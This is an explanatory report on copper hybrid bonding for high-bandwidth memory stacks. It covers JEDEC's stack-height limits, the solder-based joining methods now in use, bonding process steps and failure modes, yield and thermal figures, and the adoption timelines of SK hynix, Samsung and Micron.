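# Hybrid Bonding for High-Bandwidth Memory Stacks and the Suppliers of Bonding Equipment

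## How memory chips are stacked today, and how tall a stack may be

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of up to sixteen thin memory chips that sits beside a processor inside the same package. The leading AI processors all use it. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's supply. All three join the chips with microscopic bumps of solder. For several years they have also been developing hybrid bonding, which joins chips copper to copper without solder and so closes the gaps between them. They have put off using it in HBM more than once.

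How badly memory makers need hybrid bonding depends largely on how tall a stack may be. The industry's standards body sets a maximum height, and each time it raises that maximum, memory makers can keep using solder bumps for a while longer. A switch to hybrid bonding would also matter to equipment suppliers, because the leading makers of hybrid bonding machines are not the firms that supply most of the bonding machines in HBM factories now.

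### The parts of a stack

A *die* is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer. An HBM stack consists of several DRAM dies on top of one *base die*. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers. The base die is a logic chip that controls the flow of data, power and signals between the DRAM and the processor (Financial News, *Samsung aims to give HBM a 'brain,' while SK builds ultra-high stacks*, 2026). The industry counts only the DRAM dies, so a "12-high" stack contains thirteen chips.

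The two jobs are separate enough that the base die can be changed without changing the DRAM dies. JEDEC, the standards body for memory, says its recent SPHBM4 standard does this with current HBM4 memory. The new base die sends the stack's 2,048 data signals over 512 faster lines, so the stack can sit on a coarser mounting.

Data and power reach the upper dies through vertical copper wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs). Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, an illustrated guide to chip packaging, describes how a factory makes them. The factory etches deep holes into a finished wafer, coats the walls with an insulator and a barrier against stray copper atoms, and plates the holes full of copper. The copper still ends inside the silicon, so the factory fixes the wafer face down to a support and grinds away its back until the copper shows. This thins the wafer from 775 micrometres (µm, thousandths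 of a millimetre) to 50 µm or less, compared with 80 to 100 µm for a human hair. The factory then plates microbumps onto the exposed copper. These tiny copper pillars, capped with tin-silver solder, connect the TSVs of one die to those of the next.

SK hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 TSVs and 16,148 microbumps at its base, according to company slides in ServeTheHome's live conference report, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The TSVs occupy area that could otherwise hold memory. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK hynix's HBM3 and 0.296 for one of the company's ordinary DDR4 chips.

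### Why AI processors need it

HBM is fast mainly because it has so many data lines. A standard DDR5 memory module has 64 and an HBM4 stack has 2,048. Each line runs at roughly the same speed in both, so Silicon Almanac calculates that the stack moves about 40 times as much data per second. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so the stack sits next to the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with much finer wiring.

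AI models make heavy use of this width. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a processor running a language model reads the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far out of HBM. Patel and colleagues explain that the processor often spends more time waiting for these reads than calculating. They report that Nvidia's GB200 has 192 gigabytes (GB) of HBM, which it reads at 8 terabytes (TB) per second. Reading all of it once takes 24 milliseconds, so a model that filled the memory and needed all of it for every token could add at most about 42 tokens a second to any one conversation, even if the processor calculated faster.

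Memory chips are stacked because space along the processor's edges is short. HBM has to sit against an edge to keep the wires short, and Patel and colleagues note that only two of the four edges are free for it, because the other two carry connections to the outside. Stacking more chips adds capacity without taking up more of the edge.

HBM first appeared in an AMD graphics card in 2015 (TechPowerUp). By SK hynix's figures, bandwidth per stack rose from 460 GB per second in HBM2E to 717 in HBM3, 1,024 in HBM3E and 2,048 in HBM4, the generation now in mass production. *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that in June 2026 SK hynix showed a version of the next generation, HBM4E, that reaches 4 TB per second.

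Manufacturers can add capacity with denser dies as well as with extra layers. SK hynix's 16-high HBM4 holds 48 GB, and so does the 12-high HBM4E that it showed in June. The HBM4E stack needs four fewer layers because its dies work out at 4 GB each, compared with 3 GB each in the HBM4 stack.

### Two ways of joining the dies with solder

Samsung and Micron stack memory chips using thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), while SK hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). Wang (2024), in *Samsung Considers Hybrid Bonding a Must for 16-stack HBM*, and Patel and colleagues both report this.

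In TC-NCF, a thin polymer film covers the bumps on each die before stacking starts. A machine called a TC bonder picks up a die, lines up its bumps with the contacts on the die below, and presses down while heating it. The film softens and flows around the bumps, the solder melts and forms the joints, and the film hardens into a filling that holds the two dies together. The bonder repeats this cycle for each die, sixteen times in all for a 16-high stack.

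MR-MUF separates these jobs. A machine first stacks all the dies without forming the final joints. The stack then goes through an oven, where all the solder melts and sets at the same time (the "mass reflow"). After that, the factory fills the gaps between the dies with a liquid epoxy compound and hardens it (the "moulded underfill").

SK hynix also buys TC bonders, which it uses to align and attach the dies before an oven makes the final joints. In Samsung's and Micron's process, the bonder makes the joints itself. The trade press often calls both methods "TC bonding", as TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) does. Both methods use TC bonders, so the distinction matters less to the companies that make them.

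Each method has weaknesses. Very thin dies tend to warp, and a TC bonder's pressure helps hold them flat, but it can also damage bumps, and bonding die by die is slow. Patel and colleagues judge MR-MUF both more productive and better at shedding heat, because SK hynix's moulding compound conducts heat better than TC-NCF's film. ServeTheHome's notes on SK hynix's slides instead list TC-NCF as having higher productivity and lower thermal resistance, and MR-MUF as coping better with warping. The notes come from a live blog with an advance apology for typos, and swapping the two labels would make them agree with Patel and colleagues, so a slip is the most likely explanation. SK hynix's announcement of its 12-high HBM4 samples, carried by TechPowerUp, credits the current version of MR-MUF with better heat dissipation and less warping.

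Both methods get harder as stacks get taller. Patel and colleagues estimate the share of stacks that survive by raising the success rate of one joining step to the power of the number of steps. At 99% per step, about 89% of 12-high stacks would survive, 85% of 16-high and 82% of 20-high. Real stacks should do worse than this estimate, because a slight tilt that is harmless in one layer can add up over many.

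### The height limit and the reason for it

JEDEC limited the thickness of an HBM package to 720 µm through HBM3E and raised the limit to 775 µm for HBM4. Jaesik Lee, a vice president at SK hynix America, explained the new limit at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026). The processor and the memory stacks share one cold plate, a metal block that carries away their heat. Before attaching it, the manufacturer grinds back both the processor and the stacks until bare silicon shows. The processor comes from a standard logic wafer, which is 775 µm thick, so a taller memory stack would stand higher than the processor, and a flat plate could not sit properly on both.

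Patel and colleagues had given much the same reason a year earlier, adding that chipmaking equipment does not accept thicker wafers. One way around this would be to raise the processor on a thicker layer of moulding so that its top is level with the memory, but that lengthens the wires between them.

The old height limit of 720 µm was 55 µm less than the wafer allowed, and HBM4 uses all of that difference. Any further increase requires changing the processor as well as the memory.

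### When JEDEC agreed on 775 µm

The records show an informal agreement in early 2024 and a published standard in April 2025, though some accounts give the date as January 2026.

The earliest account is a ZDNet Korea report that several English-language sites relayed. TweakTown's *JEDEC chills on next-gen HBM4 thickness* is undated but describes Nvidia's H200 processor as upcoming, which points to early 2024. According to this article, two rounds of talks failed because some participants opposed 775 µm. The memory makers argued that 720 µm had reached its limit, and a third round settled on 775 µm for both 12-high and 16-high stacks. T0@st, a news editor at TechPowerUp, quotes ZDNet's view that the memory makers had been preparing hybrid bonding in case the limit stayed at 720 µm, but could build 16-high stacks with existing methods at 775 µm.

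That agreement was not yet final in July 2024, when JEDEC announced that the HBM4 standard was nearly complete but gave no stack height. The Asia Business Daily's *JEDEC "Next-Generation Standard Nearing Completion"* attributed the delay in the specifications to disagreement over the height, and reported that JEDEC was still working toward 775 µm.

JEDEC (2025) announced the finished HBM4 standard on 16 April 2025. Silicon Almanac notes that the press release gives no height, but five days later TrendForce's *JEDEC Finalizes HBM4 Standard, Potentially Easing Pressure on Hybrid Bonding Adoption* (2025) reported a nominal thickness of 775 µm for 12-high and 16-high HBM4. The 775 µm height therefore cannot date from January 2026. That date probably comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, which Silicon Almanac dates to that month. In the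 article, a director at the chipmaker UMC mentions a JEDEC revision "at the beginning of this year". If he was speaking in 2025, he most likely meant the HBM4 standard.

### The talks on raising it again

In March 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that JEDEC's members were discussing a limit of 825 to 900 µm for future stacks of 20 dies. TrendForce's *Industry Weigh 825–900 μm HBM Thickness for 20-High Stacks* (2026) gives two reasons for the talks. The first is that memory makers find it increasingly hard to thin the dies. The second is TSMC's SoIC technique for stacking logic chips, since a processor built this way would be several tens of micrometres thicker than 775 µm. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most AI processors, and Nvidia and Amazon Web Services reportedly plan to use SoIC.

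Thicker processors would loosen the constraint that Lee described, since the memory only has to match the height of the chip next to it, but they may not loosen it enough. Adding "several tens" of micrometres to the processor would allow a limit of 825 µm, but a limit of 900 µm would require processors to be 125 µm thicker.

The reported figures have risen since. By April, the Korean press was reporting that JEDEC was considering a height limit of about 900 µm, and one outlet expected the change to start with HBM4E, according to TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026). In July, the reported range was about 900 µm to 1,000 µm for generations including a 20-high HBM5. These reports rely largely on unnamed sources. DIGITIMES also covered the March talks, but it drew on the same ZDNet Korea story, so its article is not independent confirmation.

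JEDEC does not appear to have decided whether to raise the height limit. In late August 2026 Tom's Hardware described a higher limit as still under discussion, and JEDEC has not announced a new figure since. According to TrendForce, JEDEC usually fixes key specifications a year to a year and a half before a product goes on sale. Semiconductor Engineering expects HBM4E in production around 2027 and HBM5 at the end of the decade. On that schedule, a new limit for HBM4E would already be due or nearly due, while one for HBM5 could wait until 2027 or 2028.

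### A height budget

Some arithmetic shows how much these limits matter. For a stack of N DRAM dies,

height = base die + N × (die + gap)

The table assumes a base die of 60 µm and, where there are solder bumps, a gap of 10 µm under each DRAM die. Both numbers are illustrative and do not describe any company's product.

| DRAM dies | Height limit (µm) | Gap (µm) | Thickness left for each die (µm) |
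|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 720 | 10 | 45 |
| 12 | 775 | 10 | 50 |
| 16 | 720 | 10 | 31 |
| 16 | 775 | 10 | 35 |
| 20 | 775 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 900 | 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 37 |
| 16 | 775 | 0 | 45 |
| 20 | 775 | 0 | 36 |

Tom's Hardware reports that SK hynix thins the dies of its 16-high HBM4 to "around 50 microns". That figure cannot be exact, because sixteen 50 µm dies come to 800 µm, which exceeds the height limit even without the base die or any gaps. The same article also mentions dies of less than 50 µm, and a supplier quoted by Semiconductor Engineering gives a range of 30 to 50 µm, which includes the budget's average of 35 µm. Most of the dies must be thinner than that average, because the top die has to be much thicker than the rest to survive later handling. If the top die were 100 µm thick, for example, the other fifteen could be about 30 µm each.

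Wang cites industry sources who call it very challenging to make DRAM dies thinner than about 30 µm. The difficulty is in handling such dies and keeping them flat and unbroken through sixteen or twenty joining steps, rather than in grinding them. The equipment maker DISCO has thinned silicon to 10 µm or less in tests. A 20-high stack with solder bumps would need dies of about 26 µm to fit within the present height limit.

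Either hybrid bonding or a higher limit on stack height would recover that thickness. Hybrid bonding removes the gaps, and with twenty gaps of 10 µm that frees 200 µm, as much as raising the limit from 775 to 975 µm. Samsung reports a narrower gap of 7 µm in its 12-high HBM3E. With gaps that size, hybrid bonding would free only 140 µm in a 20-high stack, equivalent to a limit of 915 µm. So if JEDEC settles on about 900 µm, memory makers would get most of the extra room that hybrid bonding offers while still using solder.

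## How copper hybrid bonding works, and where it fails

In hybrid bonding, each chip has a polished face of insulator, usually silicon dioxide, with copper pads set into it. The technique is called hybrid because both the insulator and the copper pads bond to their counterparts on the other chip. Chipmakers already use it in volume for processors. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) lists AMD's 3D V-Cache chips and Intel's Clearwater Forest server processor, which began shipping in the first half of 2026. Those products mostly join one layer of chips to another. A 16-high HBM stack would need sixteen stacked joints between dies only a few tens of micrometres thick.

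### From polishing to heating

The factory coats the wafer with the insulator, etches holes in it and fills them with copper by electroplating. It then polishes the surface by chemical-mechanical planarization (CMP), which combines a reactive slurry with a rotating pad. According to Tom's Hardware, the height of the finished insulator may vary by no more than about 0.2 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), roughly the width of an atom, and the copper must sit a few nanometres below it. That limit is at the strict end. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that factories now routinely achieve a roughness below 1 nm. Some of the researchers work for Besi, which makes hybrid bonders.

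The copper has to start below the insulator's surface because it expands more than the insulator when heated, and its expansion has to close the whole gap between facing pads. Copper expands by about 17 parts per million per degree. Two facing pads with a combined thickness of 1 µm would thicken by about 4 nm over a rise of 250 degrees, or roughly twice that if the insulator stops them from spreading sideways.

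Polishing can easily remove too much copper and leave the pads sunken, a fault called dishing. Chen and Gupta (2025), in *YAP+*, model how hybrid bonds fail and count copper that lies either too deep or too high as a fault. If it lies too deep, heating does not close the gap between the pads, so they do not connect. If it lies too high, the swelling copper pushes the insulators apart and can peel or crack the bond. Manufacturers add dummy pads with no electrical function so that the surface polishes evenly.

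Next, the factory treats the surface with plasma, an electrically charged gas that makes the insulator chemically reactive, and then washes and dries it. From this point on, dust is the main danger. Chen and Gupta report that a particle 1 µm thick can hold the surfaces apart over an area hundreds of micrometres wide. With pads spaced 10 µm apart, a void 300 µm across would cover about 700 of them. Cutting, grinding and polishing wafers all produce particles, as does picking up a die.

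The bonder then aligns the two surfaces and brings them together at room temperature. The insulators stick at once through van der Waals forces, the weak attraction between molecules at very short range. Misalignment reduces the area where copper meets copper, which raises electrical resistance. It also brings each pad closer to the pad opposite its neighbour, which can break down the insulation between them. Chen and Gupta cite a recommended maximum error of half the diameter of the lower pad, or 2.5 µm for pads 5 µm wide, spaced 10 µm apart. Woychik and colleagues describe a Besi bonder with a specified error below 0.2 µm, so alignment should not be the hardest part of the process for HBM.

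Thin dies make this step harder because they bend. HBM dies are about one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM, according to *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026), an article from the equipment maker Applied Materials. Some bending is useful because if the die touches down at its centre first, the bond spreads outwards and pushes the air out. But Woychik and colleagues explain that bending the die this way also stretches it, which moves its pads out of line. A die curved the other way keeps its pads better aligned but traps air. They also show that stacking more layers makes the edges more likely to separate.

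Finally, the factory heats the stack to 200–300 °C. The weak attraction between the insulators turns into strong chemical bonds, and the copper pads expand until they touch. Copper atoms then move across the boundary until each pair of pads becomes one piece of metal. In *Thermal conductance across bonded SiOx-SiOx interfaces in hybrid bonding process* (2026), Zhang, Chang and colleagues heated plain oxide samples at 250 °C for two hours and could not find the join afterwards, even under an electron microscope.

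This heat is a problem for DRAM. Each cell stores a bit as a small electric charge, and heating a finished chip can make its cells leak charge faster. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, names the heating and polishing steps as causes of delay. A cooler process is gentler on the DRAM, but the copper then expands less, so the polishing must be more exact. SK hynix heated test stacks to only 200 °C and found no voids when it finished them, but voids appeared after reliability testing (Chip Scale Review, 2024). Stress from the unequal expansion of copper and insulator can also open cracks over time. Most studies of that stress are simulations, according to IEEE.tv's *Novel Metrology for Experimentally Visualizing Hybrid Bonding Induced Thermal Stress*.

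### Whole wafers or single dies

A factory can bond two whole wafers and then cut them into dies (wafer-to-wafer bonding), or cut one wafer first and place its dies individually on another (die-to-wafer bonding). Wafer-to-wafer bonding is faster and more precise because one alignment serves every die. In May 2026, at the packaging conference ECTC, the Belgian research institute imec and the equipment maker EV Group showed wafer-to-wafer bonding at a pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring pads) of 200 nm. The smallest die-to-wafer pitch at the conference was 1 µm, from the French institute CEA-Leti, as Tom's Hardware reports.

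HBM does not need pitches this fine. Semiconductor Engineering gives a pad pitch of about 10 µm for HBM4, ten times coarser than CEA-Leti's result, so wafer-to-wafer bonding is attractive for HBM mainly because it is fast.

Sources disagree on which bonding method suits HBM. Woychik and colleagues say wafer-to-wafer bonding can suit it, because that method works best when the wafers have identical layouts and similar shares of good dies. Tom's Hardware says HBM stacks require die-to-wafer bonding, because it lets the manufacturer leave out defective dies. The second argument looks stronger for tall stacks. If 95% of the dies on each DRAM wafer worked and a manufacturer bonded sixteen whole wafers together, only 44% of the stacks would contain sixteen good dies, even if every bond were perfect.

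Wafer-to-wafer bonding also requires dies of the same size. In 2023, SK hynix described an 8-high HBM3 stack with a base die of 10.8 by 9.8 mm and memory dies of 10.5 by 9.5 mm (Lee, Park and colleagues, *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*). A manufacturer would have to redesign one type of die to match the other, or attach the base die separately. The packaging company NHanced has bonded eight whole wafers, each 14 µm thick, so tall stacks are physically possible, but it is unclear how many working memory stacks such a process would yield.

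An engineer at the materials supplier Brewer Science told Semiconductor Engineering that companies are exploring a compromise between hybrid bonding and solder. DRAM dies would be hybrid-bonded face to face in pairs, and microbumps would join the pairs back to back. A 16-high stack would have eight hybrid joints and eight layers of solder, counting the one above the base die. This design would save half as much height as full hybrid bonding, and a failed hybrid joint would waste two dies instead of a whole stack. Factories would also keep using their current TC bonders.

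### Why testing is hard

Manufacturers test dies before bonding to find the good ones, but the tester presses fine metal probes onto each die's pads, which can scratch the copper and shed particles. Unlike solder bumps, hybrid bonds tolerate none of this damage. Pax Wang, a director at UMC, told Semiconductor Engineering that his company polishes the surface again after testing to repair it. That adds another step that can leave the copper too high or too low.

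Faults are also hard to find after bonding because they lie between layers of silicon. Woychik and colleagues write that ultrasound can detect voids but gives poor images of very small features, while X-ray imaging shows buried copper but becomes slow at fine scales. In April 2026, TrendForce reported that Samsung was introducing both kinds of inspection for hybrid bonding and developing equipment with the American company Onto Innovation.

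### The yield arithmetic

Patel and colleagues' estimate of stack yield applies to hybrid bonding too. If each of N joints succeeds independently with probability y,

yield = y^N

Hybrid bonding has to match the success rate of solder, a mature process, at every layer. The table gives the share of stacks that would survive bonding if every die started out good.

| Success rate per joint | 12-high | 16-high | 20-high |
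|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| 99% | 89% | 85% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

To get 95% of 20-high stacks through bonding, a manufacturer would need a success rate of about 99.7% per joint.

The top row shows the effect dust alone could have. Chen and Gupta take 0.1 particles per square centimetre as a typical density for hybrid bonding. An HBM die covers about one square centimetre, so if every particle ruined a joint, about 90.5% of joints would survive. Cutting the number of particles to a tenth would raise that to 99%, and their model also gives 99%. Spare connections can also help, but only if they are far enough from the originals that one void does not cover both. In Chen and Gupta's die-to-wafer simulations, a separation of 200 µm was generally enough.

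In practice, joint failures are not fully independent. As with solder, errors that build up over many layers lower the yield of working stacks, while clustering of faults in the same few stacks raises it by leaving more of the others intact.

### Gains in height, connections and energy

The most immediate gain is a thinner stack, because hybrid bonding removes the solder gaps. SK hynix reported that it made an 8-high package 15% thinner, according to Chip Scale Review. That is close to the 17% expected from the company's solder-bonded stack, in which eight gaps of 15 µm took up 120 µm of the 720 µm package.

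Hybrid bonding also allows far more connections. A square grid of pads has 10,000 pads per square millimetre at a 10 µm pitch and a million at 1 µm. Processors that share work between stacked chips can use this density, but HBM4 does not need it. Since solder still works at a pitch of about 10 µm, Semiconductor Engineering concludes that hybrid bonding at that pitch would not be economical. That could change with HBM5, which the magazine expects to have 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4.

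Shorter connections with lower resistance also save energy. An engineering director at the packaging company ASE told the magazine that hybrid bonding uses about a tenth as much energy per bit as microbumps. Chen and Gupta cite less than 0.05 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. At HBM4's 2,048 GB per second, that would come to about 0.8 watts per stack, compared with 8 watts for connections that used ten times as much energy per bit. These figures cover only the connections between chips. Reading the memory cells also takes energy, so the whole stack would save a smaller percentage.

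### How much better hybrid bonding conducts heat

Heat from the lower dies has to pass through every joint above them to reach the cold plate. Each joint adds thermal resistance, which is the temperature rise per watt of heat flowing through it. Hybrid bonding should lower this resistance by replacing thick layers of solder and polymer with thin layers of copper and insulator.

Samsung and SK hynix presented tests of hybrid bonding's thermal resistance at ECTC in 2023, summarised in Chip Scale Review. Samsung found that hybrid bonding lowered the thermal resistance of a 16-high stack by 15–30% compared with TC-NCF. SK hynix found a 22% reduction in an 8-high stack compared with MR-MUF when metal covered 20% of the joint area in both. When the hybrid bond had only 8% metal, the reduction fell to 13%. *Thermal Issues Related to Hybrid Bonding of 3D-Stacked High Bandwidth Memory*, a review by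 Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), also cites a 47% reduction for a 16-high stack, but that figure comes from a simulation.

In a Samsung simulation, hybrid bonding cut the thermal resistance of a joint by more than 80% compared with MR-MUF. The thermal resistance of the whole stack falls much less because heat must also cross the silicon and wiring of each die.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because Samsung and SK hynix disagree even about their existing methods. Chip Scale Review reports that the same Samsung simulation gave joints made with the company's own method, TC-NCF, 35% lower thermal resistance than joints made with SK hynix's method, MR-MUF. SK hynix measured working 8-high stacks and found that memory chips joined by MR-MUF ran 14 °C cooler than those joined by TC-NCF. Lee, Park and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of metal bumps that MR-MUF allows.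 A percentage improvement over "conventional bonding" therefore means little unless the source specifies the kind of bonding and how much metal it contained.

In *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a bonding layer conducts heat in a stack of six hybrid-bonded dies, which they do not identify as DRAM. They polished the stack at a shallow angle to expose the layer, heated the surface with laser pulses and tracked how quickly it cooled. The layer has two halves, one from each die. The half with 25% copper had a thermal conductivity of 1.76 to 4.34 watts per metre per degree, and the half with 4% copper had one of 1.14 to 1.75. From the share of copper alone, the researchers had expected about 100 and 20. They suggest several causes for the low values, including a poorly conducting insulator near the join and the scattering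 of electrons in very small pieces of copper.

Simulations that assume heat flows freely through the copper would therefore overstate the benefit. Even so, the layer's thermal resistance is low because it is so thin. The two halves are 450 and 550 nm thick, and their combined resistance is about 0.5 mm²·K/W (degrees of temperature difference for each watt crossing a square millimetre). Lee, Kim and colleagues cite older measurements of 1.2 for a hybrid joint and 4.2 for a microbump joint. The samples differ, but both results favour hybrid bonding.

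In the other study, Zhang and colleagues tested the join between two layers of plain oxide, without copper. The join added less thermal resistance than an extra 9.2 nm of oxide would, so a well-made join is a negligible barrier to heat. However, their samples cannot be used to determine how joins in a DRAM stack would age.

Feng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal Characterization of HBMs Integrated via Hybrid Bonding*, compared two manufacturing sequences for a hybrid-bonded HBM stack. The first makes pads on both sides of each die before stacking. The second makes the pads on the second side only after the die is in place, and fills the spaces between dies as the stack grows. The second sequence had lower thermal resistance and fitted more dies into the same height, because it allows thinner dies and needs no moulding compound.

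Even a stack with good joints can overheat near a hot processor. Imec simulated a future design with four stacks, each with twelve hybrid-bonded DRAM dies, directly on top of a graphics processor. I-Connect007 reports that the simulated processor reached 141.7 °C under AI training workloads, and that changes to the chips and the wider system lowered that to 70.8 °C.

### Samsung's claim and the rival cooling structures

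In a video at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Samsung said that hybrid bonding lowers thermal resistance by more than 20% compared with thermocompression bonding, according to the Asia Business Daily. This agrees with Samsung's results from 2023. The company also said that hybrid bonding supports stacks of 16 or more layers.

Two months later SK hynix announced iHBM, which leaves the joints between the dies as they are. It adds pieces of silicon-based material that conduct heat but not electricity where the base die connects to the processor, the hottest part of the stack. Heat can then leave without passing through the memory dies. SK hynix claims that iHBM cuts thermal resistance by more than 30% compared with "existing designs", according to The Korea Times (2026). Rißka covers Samsung's rival structure, the Heat Path Block, in *HBM der Zukunft*, a report from the Hot Chips conference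 in August 2026.

The 20% and 30% claims do not show that iHBM cools better than hybrid bonding, because they use different baselines. Samsung compares against a thermocompression-bonded stack, while SK hynix compares against an unspecified existing design, presumably one of its own MR-MUF stacks. The figures may also describe different heat paths, since hybrid bonding improves heat flow up through the whole stack and iHBM targets one hot area near the bottom. A fair comparison would test hybrid bonding, iHBM and the Heat Path Block in stacks of the same height, with the same power and cooling.

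A manufacturer could in principle combine hybrid bonding with an extra heat path. But TrendForce's *SK hynix Introduces iHBM Solution, Targets HBM5 Adoption* reports that iHBM uses SK hynix's existing MR-MUF process and that SK hynix plans to include it in HBM5. If iHBM works as claimed, SK hynix will be able to cool taller stacks while still joining them with solder.

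## When SK hynix, Samsung and Micron plan to adopt it

No memory maker yet sells a hybrid-bonded HBM stack in volume. SK hynix has ruled out hybrid bonding for HBM4E, Samsung plans to use it for some HBM4E, and Micron has given no date. Most of the more specific dates come from Korean press reports that cite unnamed sources.

### SK hynix

On 28 April 2026, Kim Jong-hoon, a technical leader at SK hynix, told a conference in Seoul that the company had verified a 12-high stack joined by hybrid bonding. Zafar reports in *SK hynix Verifies 12-Die Hybrid Bonded HBM Stack* that Kim would not disclose the yield but said preparations were "much further along than in the past". According to Digital Today, Kim also said that yields were meaningfully better than two years earlier and that cost was still an unsolved problem. The verification shows that the process can work, but people outside the company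 cannot tell how often it works without a yield figure.

Digital Today also reports that SK hynix planned to keep using MR-MUF, its solder method, up to 16-high HBM3E. "HBM3E" may be a mistake for HBM4, because SK hynix's 16-high HBM4, which customers were testing in August, also uses MR-MUF.

SK hynix's clearest statement on timing came from Jaesik Lee, who said at the Hot Chips conference on 23 August that the company did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E. Tom's Hardware concludes that HBM5 is the earliest possible debut, but Lee's statement does not commit SK hynix to using it in HBM5. Herald Economy's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026) reports that the company also said at Hot Chips that it was developing hybrid bonding for stacks of 20 or more dies.

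At an industry conference in San Jose on 9 September, Kim Ji-hoon, a senior director at SK hynix America, said the company would not compromise on two conditions for adoption, a yield of 90–98% and a lifetime of three to five years, according to Herald Economy. If the yield refers to bonding a whole 20-high stack, between 99.5% and 99.9% of individual joints would have to succeed. A stack that meets the yield condition could still fail the lifetime condition, since voids appeared in SK hynix's earlier test stacks only after reliability testing.

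Outside accounts make SK hynix sound more eager. In March 2026, unnamed industry sources claimed that it had ordered its first hybrid bonding system for mass production. *SK hynix to adopt hybrid bonding early, launch HBM5 in three years* (Lim, 2026) reports a forecast from the market research firm Counterpoint, and *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (Yu, 2026) also describes the company as moving early. But Counterpoint Research's *Hybrid Bonding Expands from Logic to Memory* puts mass adoption at HBM5, which it expects SK hynix to introduce in 2029 or 2030. These accounts are compatible with Lee's statement, because SK hynix would have good reason to buy equipment several years ahead if it wants a reliable process by then.

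### Samsung

Samsung has been more willing to name the HBM generation in which it would adopt hybrid bonding. Wang reported that in 2024 Samsung considered the technology a must for 16-high stacks. In May 2025 it publicly committed to using it for HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware. But TrendForce reported in July 2026 that Samsung had made HBM4 with thermocompression instead.

Samsung described a more modest plan on its 29 January 2026 earnings call. Asia Business Daily reports that Samsung had delivered hybrid-bonded samples based on HBM4 to major customers in the previous quarter and planned "some commercialization" at the HBM4E stage. The phrase could mean one version of the product, one customer or a small volume.

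Three weeks earlier, the Korean magazine Sisa Journal had reported that Samsung was supplying such prototypes to customers including Nvidia, with a yield of only about 10%. The story, relayed in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Fuels HBM4 Race* (2026), also gives 2028 as Samsung's target for 16-high HBM4E with hybrid bonding. The earnings call supports the claim about samples, but the magazine's report is the only source for the yield.

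If the figure is right, the process was far from ready. If the prototypes had 16 DRAM dies and every loss came from a bad joint, a 10% yield would mean that about 87% of joints succeeded. A 90% yield, the bottom of SK hynix's range, would require 99.3% of joints to succeed, so Samsung would have to cut the failure rate per joint roughly twentyfold, from about 13% to 0.7%.

Samsung's later statements leave the schedule uncertain. In February 2026, an executive said the company had secured hybrid bonding technology, according to Financial News (2026). On its website, Samsung says it is "preparing to adopt" the technique in line with the JEDEC standard, but it does not name an HBM generation. In March, TrendForce, citing ZDNet Korea, reported that Samsung would probably introduce hybrid bonding only partially, and in 16-high HBM4E at the earliest.

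Samsung (2026) began shipping the first HBM4E samples around 1 June. They are 12-high, and the company credits "proven processes" from its HBM4 production. If hybrid bonding reaches HBM4E, it will therefore probably be in a later, 16-high version, which Samsung will have reason to make only if customers want it.

### Micron

Micron appears not to have publicly committed to hybrid bonding for any generation of HBM. Its Hot Chips talk in August 2026 mentioned the technique only as one way to deal with heat. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists it with liquid cooling and changes to the solder and the moulding at the sides of the stack. Rißka called the talk a history lesson and noted that Micron gave no real outlook on HBM4E or HBM5.

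Micron has said more about its HBM products than about how it will bond the dies in them. In March 2026 it announced volume shipments of 12-high HBM4 and samples of a 16-high version, but did not name the bonding method for either (Micron, 2026). TrendForce had reported in January that Micron was still using TC-NCF. In May Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's global operations, said that the company's first HBM4E would follow the JEDEC standard and ramp up in 2027, according to TrendForce (2026). That schedule leaves little time to introduce a new bonding process in the first version.

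Micron is doing development work in the area. According to a speaker biography published by the trade association SEMI, Michel Koopmans leads a Micron team in Boise, Idaho, that works on wafer-to-wafer and chip-to-wafer bonding. The biography does not mention hybrid bonding by name or connect the work to a product. Digital Today, citing only industry sources, lists Micron among the companies considering a phased introduction. Lim goes further, describing all three makers as pushing to introduce hybrid bonding from HBM4 onward. Micron was already shipping HBM4 in volume when that article appeared in April 2026.

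### How the forecasts moved

In October 2024, TrendForce's *HBM5 20hi Stack to Adopt Hybrid Bonding Technology, Potentially Transforming Business Models* (2024) reported that manufacturers were undecided about using hybrid bonding in 16-high HBM4 but had decided to use it in 20-high HBM5. A later TrendForce article, citing the Korean newspaper Sedaily, forecast earlier adoption, with Samsung starting trial production of hybrid-bonded HBM4 by the end of 2025 and SK hynix following with HBM4E.

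| Date | Expected debut in HBM | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Possibly 16-high HBM4; 20-high HBM5 otherwise | TrendForce |
| May 2025 | HBM4, at Samsung | Samsung, via Tom's Hardware |
| Undated, before the end of 2025 | HBM4 trial production at Samsung; HBM4E at SK hynix | Sedaily, via TrendForce |
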